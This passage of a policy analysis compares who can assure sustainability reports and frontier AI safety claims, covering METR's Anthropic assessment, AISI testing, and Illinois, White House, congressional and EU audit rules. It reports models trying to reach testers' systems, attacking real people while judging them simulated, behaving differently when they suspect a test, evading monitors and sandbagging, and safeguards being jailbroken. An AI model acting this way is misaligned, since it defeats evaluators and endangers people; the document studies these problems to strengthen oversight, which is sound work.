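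But accountants may not apply the same standards outside financial accounts. Michelon and colleagues describe an experiment by Moroney and Trotman, who asked 82 Big Four audit managers whether an uncorrected difference of 6.6% would make a report materially wrong. The managers were more likely to say yes for financial accounts than for a report on water use. Assurance specialists also told Michelon and colleagues that accountants often struggle with unfamiliar subject matter, and that staff tend to move on once they have learned it.

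Accountants also benefit from their reputation, and this has been easier to test because researchers can choose the provider in an experiment. In *Impact of assurance and assurer's professional affiliation on financial analysts' assessment*, Pflugrath, Roebuck and Simnett (2011) tested how credible analysts in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States found corporate responsibility reports that had no assurance, assurance from an accountant, or assurance from a sustainability consultant. Overall, analysts found reports more credible if they had assurance, and more credible still if an accountant had given it. But the preference for accountants came from the American analysts. Those in Australia and the United Kingdom saw little difference between accountants and consultants.

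This experiment avoids the selection problem, but it measures belief rather than accuracy. Reputation can affect who gets hired whether or not it reflects better work. Audit committee chairs told the FRC that providers outside the larger audit firms "are not recognised names", and many companies said they struggled to judge a provider's likely quality. If buyers can't judge quality, they may reasonably choose a provider their investors know.

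Specialists know the subject and may notice when a factory's reported waste is implausible for what it makes. The best evidence for this explanation is the improvement in US emissions figures, assured mostly by engineers and consultants, though general assurance skills may also have contributed. The evidence from changes of method is mixed. Michelon and colleagues link such changes only to consultancies, as one might expect if subject knowledge matters, but Chen and colleagues found the odds of a change 1.29 times as high with accounting firms.

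A mixed team could in principle combine these strengths. Sabbatucci and colleagues cite the view that no single group has all the skills sustainability assurance needs. This is plausible, but the studies above can't test it because they sort providers by the type of firm that signed the report. An audit firm may have assigned chemists to the job, and a certifier may have hired a former auditor to lead it. *Variation in sustainability assurance practice*, by Channuntapipat and colleagues, found that practice varies within each group as well as between them, which is another reason to be wary of averages for "accountants" and "others".

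### Whether to admit non-accountants

Governments have little reason, based on the evidence, to exclude specialists from assuring emissions figures. Assurance improved the figures in a market where specialists did most of the work, and studies of error correction have reached different conclusions about whether accountants do better. A government might still prefer auditors because they are easier to supervise.

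Much less is known about the rest of a sustainability report. The restatements that Michelon and colleagues collected involved environmental data 286 times and social data only 35 times, and the social data were mostly accident rates and similar figures. Restatements of such figures are little evidence of whether either kind of firm would notice a false claim about working conditions at a supplier.

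The studies also don't test the kind of provider that ISSA 5000 or the CSRD would admit. Their "other providers" range from small sustainability consultancies to large engineering firms, in a market that mostly had no entry requirements. Even if the average consultancy caught fewer errors than the average accounting firm, a certifier that had met strict rules on ethics, competence and quality might do as well as the accounting firm. The first CSRD reports provide no evidence on such certifiers, because none of the 268 companies hired one.

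## Who checks AI safety claims now, and what is each kind of firm able to judge?

Evaluation labs and government institutes test what frontier models can do, while certifiers and accounting firms check how AI developers manage themselves and protect their systems. None of them is competent to judge a whole safety report. METR, a small nonprofit evaluation lab in Berkeley, has probably come closest to assuring a developer's safety claims. But its most ambitious report, on the AI company Anthropic in November 2026, lacks several parts of an assurance report.

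### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a developer's safety report claims that a new model cannot guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and that filters stop people from using it for hacking. The report also claims that the company ran every test its safety policy requires before release, and that only forty named employees can copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run the model.

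The claim about biological weapons concerns what the model can do, and the evidence for it is a set of tests in which skilled people tried hard to make the model succeed. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Judging this takes a machine-learning engineer and a biologist who can tell whether the model's answers would really help. High scores can mislead too, because models sometimes cheat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once set a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. AISI reports that the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, which somebody who saw only the score would have missed.

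Claims about safeguards, such as the hacking filters, need evidence from people who try to break those safeguards. The UK government said in December 2025 that AISI's testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, so a claim that filters "stop" misuse is false if taken literally. A checker can only measure how much expert effort it takes to defeat the filters, and somebody else has to decide how much effort is enough.

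Checking whether the company followed its own procedures looks more like ordinary audit work. The checker would list the models in use, pick some, and look for dated test results and minutes of the release decisions. Accountants and certifiers do this routinely, but a safety policy may contain thresholds that they cannot interpret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. An auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic wrote the report on time without noticing how close the figure was to two.

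The claim about the forty employees concerns security controls. The evidence includes access lists, system logs and former employees' user accounts, sampled over several months, and attempts to break in. IT auditors and security testers already do this work for banks and cloud companies. But at an AI developer, some of the users with access to internal systems are AI agents, so the controls include the software that monitors them. Few conventional IT auditors probably have much experience testing that software.

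### Who does the work now

**Evaluation labs** test models, and some also review what developers write about their models. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. One conclusion, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

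A review that METR published in May 2026 is closer to assurance, because it tests another organisation's claim. Anthropic had said that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A staff survey was too small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. An assurance provider working under ISSA 5000 would probably have had to object earlier, since management must have a reasonable basis for its claim before the provider accepts the job.

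**Security testers** look for ways past a company's defences. In the best-documented example from 2026, the testers were two AI safety research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, rather than a commercial security firm. They spent three weeks inside OpenAI attacking the system that monitors its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this. Commercial firms are entering the field too. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as one of its evaluators in October. A security test gives good evidence of the weaknesses it finds, but weaker evidence that no others exist.

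**Government institutes** can test models before release and have subject experts whom a small lab would struggle to hire. By its own count, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. Its work can go wrong in ways that few auditors have to consider. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test while taking one of AISI's hacking tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the situation was rerun in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. AISI informs governments and does not sign opinions for investors or customers.

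**Accredited certifiers** use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company must set a policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, assign responsibilities and audit itself. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. Such certificates normally last three years, with annual surveillance audits. The certificate shows that Anthropic has a working process for assessing risk, but not whether a particular model is dangerous or whether Anthropic assessed it correctly.

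**Accounting firms** mostly check AI companies through SOC 2 examinations, which assess a service company's controls over security and related matters against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. A "Type 2" report covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and only a licensed accounting firm can issue one. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer SOC 2 reports to business customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement, so the public can't read them.

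Accountants are now trying to add technical testing. In 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and helps insure AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes it as a SOC 2 examination paired with certification under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, which includes technical tests of the agents and quarterly retests. Desai runs Schellman and has an interest in selling such work, but she concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. The offering is aimed at businesses that buy or sell AI agents, and a certificate for a customer-service agent would be little evidence of whether the underlying model could help build a weapon.

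### METR's assessment of Anthropic, step by step

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than before, and how much of the change is due to AI. If AI greatly speeds up the design of new models, Anthropic and everyone else have less time to find out what each one can do.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

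The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it has risen since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR then tested how much its estimate of 1.9 depended on its assumptions. Other reasonable ways of analysing Anthropic's scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. The estimate from Anthropic's models alone may be higher because the company's older models scored below their actual ability, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The second explanation would give more support to the estimate of 1.9, but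 outsiders have little means of choosing between them.

The cause was harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

METR concludes that Anthropic is likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, most, though not necessarily all, of the METR staff on the project held this view. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks as METR did.

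Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

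Set against the parts of an assurance report, METR's work compares as follows.

| Part of an assurance report | METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Three separate parties | Present: Anthropic, METR and the public |
| A claim by the company | Mostly absent: METR made its own estimate |
| Criteria | Partial: a defined index and comparison period, but no agreed rule for choosing among the analyses |
| Evidence | Present, though readers can see only some of it |
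| Written conclusion | Present, with reasons why it might be wrong |
| Level of assurance | Absent: METR gives ranges and describes its uncertainty instead |
| Outside rules on ethics and quality | Absent: METR follows its own published approach |
| Inspection of the provider's files | Absent |

On the same day, METR partly filled the gap in the second row. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) tested what Anthropic had published in August. It agreed that the models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Together, the two documents look much like an assurance engagement, with the measurement in one and the conclusion on the company's claim in the other.

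Readers of a financial audit report don't see the invoices either, so the redactions are less unusual than they sound. But an inspector can open a financial auditor's file and punish poor work, whereas a reader who doubts METR's figure of two has nobody to ask. Midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. This is less conspicuous than the redactions but seems more serious by an auditor's standards, because it limits what the provider itself can find out, not just what readers see. Under ISSA 5000, a provider that lost access to evidence it needed would have to consider qualifying its conclusion. METR's estimate of acceleration could stand without the check, but the public still has no outside assessment of how Anthropic divides its computing power.

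Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe such differences. They considered the lowest level to be the best of existing practice in January 2026. Checkers at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The second level requires more access and a view of the whole company's risks, and METR's assessment partly meets that standard. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

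### Why the skill is scarce and ages quickly

An accountant who learned to trace an invoice in 2010 can still use the same method, but a model evaluator's methods may fail within a year or two because the models improve and start to behave differently when tested.

The most awkward problem is that a model may suspect that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 often believed the people it was attacking were part of the evaluation. A model that behaves well while it suspects a test may do so for the right reasons, but a tester can't assume that it would behave the same way with a customer. Testing the haulage company's emissions would pose the same problem if its engines could detect a test bench.

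If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence, but its bad behaviour is still strong evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss an attack on the grounds that the model reasoned its victims were simulated, which someone new to the field might easily do. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

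Evaluators often read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, partly to see whether it has noticed the test, but this method is also becoming less reliable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by the nonprofit lab Transluce, published in August 2026, in which models adapted their answers to who the user appeared to be. They tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to be an employee of an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that this is no longer visible in newer ones. An evaluator who works through an employee's account might therefore see slightly more careful behaviour than a customer would, with no sign in the reasoning that the model had adapted.

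AISI expected some of this. For *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May, its researchers interviewed 25 experts about how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. Tests also become less useful for the more ordinary reason that models get better at them. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score so near the top that the results can't show further improvement.

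Training more people is slow because much of the knowledge comes from handling unreleased models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise first among an evaluator's needs, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. By that standard, neither a team of accountants nor a team of machine-learning researchers could audit a frontier developer alone. That standard is demanding, since financial auditors don't employ a counterpart for every job at a bank, but it is reasonable for the roles that affect safety.

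### How much capacity there is

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who can do this work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field create an accreditation scheme for frontier AI auditors, so there was no register to count from. The available figures each cover a single organisation.

METR lists pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, a partnership with AISI, and technical help for the EU's AI Office. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team inside Anthropic's offices has six members. Besides METR and Accenture, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Demand for this work will grow further, because in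 September 2026 several large developers promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors or evaluators.

METR spent eleven weeks, with two and a half people, on a narrow set of questions at one company. That is about 28 person-weeks. If each of the four kinds of claim took as much effort at each of the five developers that METR lists, one round of checks would take roughly 560 person-weeks, or about twelve people working for a year. Quarterly rounds would take almost fifty people. A thorough check of a company's security or procedures would probably take more work, so the real number might be several times higher.

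Even a few hundred people would be a small department at a Big Four audit firm, but they would need current experience of frontier models, and developers compete to hire people who have it. Audit firms could quickly supply staff to check records, conduct interviews and review security controls, which would free evaluators for work that only they can do. But the firms could do little to relieve the shortage of people who can tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming in a test.

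### Which firms can judge which claims

The ratings below are judgements about what each kind of provider does now, based on the work described above. "Partly" means a provider can judge some of the necessary evidence but would need outside help with the rest.

| Claim | Evaluation labs | Security testers | Government institutes | Certifiers | Accounting firms | Gap that none fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
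| What the model can do | Yes | Partly, for hacking | Yes | No | No | A formal conclusion, at a stated level of assurance, on the version customers use |
| How well safeguards work | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | An agreed standard for how much resistance is enough |
| Whether the company followed its procedures | Partly: technical thresholds | No | No | Partly: whether a management process exists and works | Partly: records and decisions | One conclusion covering both the records and the technical judgements |
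| Whether security controls operate | Partly: monitoring of AI agents | Yes, at the time of the test | Partly | Partly | Yes, for conventional controls over a period | A public conclusion that covers theft of weights and misuse of access by AI agents |

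## What do laws and agreements say about who may audit a frontier developer?

Illinois will let any competent firm, whatever its profession, audit a frontier developer. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 can apparently hire any auditor they like. A draft bill in Congress would require auditors to obtain a government licence. The EU asks developers to use outside evaluators but lets each developer judge whether those evaluators are qualified.

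### What Illinois requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require frontier developers to hire an auditor, when it enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Two earlier state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, impose transparency and reporting duties but don't require an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

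A company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and its group earned more than $500 million in the previous year. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first reaches that size, whichever is later.

Section 10 requires the company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it protects the model's weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and complies even if they are lenient, as long as it keeps to them. The auditor does not have to decide whether they are strict enough.

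The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Since the audit covers the whole section, it should also cover this ban. If a developer states that its model cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon, the auditor would need to find out whether the developer had reasonable grounds for saying so, which requires someone who can judge the tests behind the claim.

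The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm can therefore qualify without such experts on its permanent staff if it has hired some before. Read literally, the clause could exclude a firm that hires its first AI experts for this audit. An evaluation lab would easily meet the technical requirement, but it would still have to show that it can perform an audit. The Act requires no licence, examination or professional membership.

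To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making any part of the fee depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest". The term presumably covers shares and loans, and it can't cover the audit fee, which the Act permits. Whether it covers a large consulting contract is much less clear. An audit firm that earned ten times its audit fee by helping the developer install new software might argue that a customer relationship is not a financial interest. IESSA would treat such a contract as a possible threat to independence and would ban many of the services outright for a listed client. Illinois also does not limit how long an auditor may serve or how much of its income may come from one developer. The auditor must instead disclose how it manages conflicts of interest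 and any conflicts its team members have.

The Act mentions outside evaluators separately from the auditor. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must summarise how far such evaluators were involved. An evaluation lab could apparently do both jobs for the same company, first testing a model and later auditing the company's use of those tests. Accountants would call this a self-review threat, but the Act does not clearly forbid it.

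### What the auditor sees and what readers get

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, which is understandable when the material would help a thief or a competitor. But an assurance provider under ISSA 5000 must keep a file from which an experienced outsider could reconstruct its work, which might be difficult without notes.

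A right to materials may also give a technical evaluator less access than they need. The Act does not expressly mention interviewing staff or running new tests on a model. An auditor could argue that access to the model is reasonably necessary to check a statement about what it can do, and the developer could answer that a model is not "materials". It would be better for the two sides to settle this in the contract.

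The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, set out the methods and information used, list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. Such a report is close to an assurance report, although the Act does not mention limited or reasonable assurance. Two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both conclude that a developer had substantially complied, and readers would have to infer the difference from the description of methods.

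Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. The Act does not entitle them to the full report or the auditor's working papers, though it keeps both confidential if the state obtains them by other means.

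Only developers can be fined under the Act, including for failing to hire an auditor, so an auditor faces no penalty under it for careless work. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The emergency management agency will publish a list of the large developers registered with it, but it has no duty to list auditors, approve them or inspect their work.

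### "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices"

The Illinois Act requires the auditor to work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean a specific set of rules that the AICPA writes for audits of financial statements. These rules require auditors to be independent and their firms to manage quality. If Illinois meant these rules, the Act adopts much of the accountants' system, including several protections that it otherwise lacks.

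It probably did not mean to reserve the work for accountants. The AICPA's auditing standards cover financial statements, and an accountant asked whether a company had complied with a safety law would normally use a separate set, the attestation standards. Reading the phrase as a term of art would therefore direct even accountants to the wrong standards. The Act also never mentions a licensed accountant, and the only expertise it names is in the safety of frontier models. The phrase more naturally means that the auditor must follow a recognised set of audit standards suited to the job. A court could still disagree, but the Attorney General's view will matter most at first because only the Attorney General can bring a case under the Act.

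AB 1405, a bill introduced in the California Legislature in 2025, shows how lawmakers could avoid the ambiguity. It would require AI auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices appropriate to the system or model being audited" and to document their procedures in enough detail for a third party to judge whether they had done so. The quoted wording has no special meaning for accountants, but it depends even more on an industry having agreed on its best practices.

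An evaluation lab that wanted to audit under the Illinois law would have at least three established standards to choose from.

The closest in name is the US Government Accountability Office's *Government Auditing Standards* (the "Yellow Book"), which contains the "generally accepted government auditing standards". These include rules for performance audits, which examine whether a programme works or follows its requirements. Performance auditors need not be accountants, but they must be independent and competent. Their organisation must manage quality and have another organisation review its work at least every three years. The Yellow Book was written for government programmes, but a private lab could adopt it by contract. Finding a suitable peer reviewer might be the hardest part, since few organisations do this work.

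ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general assurance standard, would also fit. A lab using it would have to follow the accountants' ethics and quality rules or equally demanding ones. The third choice is ISO/IEC 17029, the standard for verifiers, ideally with accreditation if an accreditor will offer it for AI safety claims.

All three explain how to plan an audit, gather evidence and reach a conclusion, but not how to find out whether a model is hiding an ability. The auditor would have to rely on "best practices" for that, and these are still unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most.

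Some opponents criticized the law on this ground. According to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while the technology trade group Chamber of Progress called the audit rules "all liability and no standards". The complaint about standards has some merit, because a developer can't be sure which ones will satisfy the state. The complaint about liability seems weaker, because the largest penalty for one violation is $3 million and the law applies only to companies with revenue of more than $500 million.

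### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for outside checks too, but by agreement with the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord, one page of which consists of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

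1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

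This resembles the way banks and other large companies organise their controls, and an accounting firm would find it familiar. But the word "evaluator" also covers METR and similar labs. Mascellino's account gives no definition of "auditor" or "evaluator", and a single page of text leaves little room for one. The two kinds of firm would probably do different work. To test whether a company's monitoring of its AI agents works, an auditor might sample the alerts from the past six months and check what staff did about each one, while an evaluator might try to get a misbehaving agent past the monitor. Either would satisfy the accord, so a company would presumably be tempted to choose the one less likely to embarrass it.

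The external auditor's report goes to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish it. If only the company reads the report, the work does not count as assurance in ICAEW's sense. A board may still find the report very useful, but the public would learn only that the company had hired an auditor.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) treats it as a continuation of self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The article also quotes a line from the accord that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Desai, whose firm sells this kind of assurance,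 responded in November by asking who audits the AI auditors.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the six companies. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which is now part of it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's statement that the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. That wording omits the accord's mention of an evaluator and its narrower task of assessing whether controls work. Neither omission is necessarily deliberate, but a company that planned to hire an evaluation lab might want to ask whether the task force would accept one.

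The order of the dates is also awkward, because an auditor would sign a contract before knowing what standards to measure the controls against. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December, but need not have minimum standards for their controls until 31 January 2027. Under ISSA 5000, a provider must judge whether the criteria are suitable before it accepts the work. The companies also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January. Stan notes that no date has been fixed for the auditors to finish.

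Neither the Jerusalem Post nor Stan names a firm that any of the six has hired for this purpose. Anthropic already works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and one of them could perhaps qualify. Anthropic would then have to consider whether an evaluator that had helped test its models was independent enough to judge its controls.

Complying with the accord is unlikely to excuse a developer from the Illinois audit. The state's emergency management agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute, and a developer is deemed to comply with the Illinois Act to the extent that it follows that document. But the document must require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the Act, and the accord is voluntary, so it does not require audits.

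### Licensed verifiers in Congress

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan dated 2 June 2026, would have the government license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to audit frontier developers. Each large frontier developer would have to hire an IVO within a year of the bill's passage and have an audit every six months after that.

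The Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would grant the licences. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would check that developers corrected their failings. The Director could license an applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on the decision.

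The draft does not require applicants to be accountants, engineers or members of any other profession. It comes closest when it requires the IVO's "lead audit and assessment partner or equivalent responsible official" to sign each report and certify that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts. "Partner" is a term used in accounting firms, but a laboratory director would surely count as an equivalent official.

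Like an Illinois auditor, an IVO would check whether the developer followed its framework, but it would also judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. The draft defines protection as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. No accounting standard offers a method for that comparison, and no evaluation lab has one that others generally accept. The Director would therefore in effect have to approve each applicant's own method.

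An IVO would also have wider access. It could ask for records, staff and systems as well as unredacted materials, and it would have to disclose any material limit on what it saw. If it found that a breach of the law posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have seven days to refer the matter to the US Attorney General. IESSA is milder here, since a provider is mostly expected to raise the matter with the client and consider going further.

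The Director would have to revoke an IVO's licence on any of several grounds. Some concern the IVO's conduct, such as a misleading plan, a failure to follow the plan, or a loss of independence. Another is the use of obsolete methods, which suits a field where tests become outdated within a year or two. The harshest is that a model the IVO verified failed to achieve acceptable protection, because an IVO could then lose its licence even if it had tested the model as well as anyone could. Financial regulators, by contrast, generally punish auditors for bad work, regardless of what happened to the client.

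In return, the draft sharply limits IVOs' liability. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This would help attract firms that could not insure themselves against a disaster costing billions. It would also remove the fear of being sued for negligence, one of the pressures that keep financial auditors careful, so the quality of IVOs' work would depend heavily on the Director.

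Accountants might object to the IVO's duty to recommend corrective action and later sign an opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate. Auditors often suggest improvements, but an IVO that prescribed a new monitoring system in detail would be judging its own design at the next audit.

The public would see less than in Illinois. IVOs would send their reports to the Director, and state attorneys general could ask for them, but the draft does not require anyone to publish them and exempts them from freedom of information requests. The scheme would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The first audits would be due after a year, so each developer might go through four or five rounds.

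The value of an IVO's licence depends on the independence of whoever grants it. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff of the Commerce Department's AI centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The centre, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, appears to be CAISI renamed. If so, the body that would license IVOs may be open to pressure from an administration that has praised the industry for policing itself.

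By December, members of Congress had moved towards a larger role for government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials would do much of what the June draft gave to private firms.

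### Evaluators and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but does not require them to hire an auditor. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) provides for outside checks. Developers can sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025.

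The code's safety and security chapter normally requires a developer to have independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test a model. The evaluators must know the relevant risk, such as biological weapons, have skill and experience in testing models, and protect the information they receive. These conditions suit a lab like METR or SecureBio. An accounting firm could meet them only by hiring people who already do this work.

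The code does not require outside evaluators for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, or when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it could reward a developer for a half-hearted search.

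The developer decides whether an evaluator is qualified and explains its choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can object if the explanation is poor, but it does not approve evaluators in advance. The code also does not set rules for how evaluators must run their organisations, as ISQM 1 does for assurance firms. Evaluators test the model, but they do not have to conclude whether the developer's safety claims are true as a whole.

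Elsewhere, the AI Act does have a full system for approving private checkers, called notified bodies, which assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. A national authority must find that a notified body is competent, impartial and free of ties to the companies it assesses, and that it has adequate quality management. The body may not sell those companies consultancy, and the authority continues to monitor it. Many notified bodies are certifiers or testing laboratories, and accreditation can serve as evidence that they meet the conditions.

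This system barely applies to frontier developers. It covers particular uses of AI, such as components in medical devices and some facial recognition systems, and even then the law lets many providers assess themselves. A general-purpose model doesn't need a notified body's certificate, however capable it is. The EU therefore has stricter rules for whoever checks the software in a medical scanner than for whoever tests whether a frontier model could help make a weapon. A practical reason for this is that Europe has certified medical devices for decades, while nobody yet has a settled method for certifying a frontier model.

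### How the texts compare with ISSA 5000

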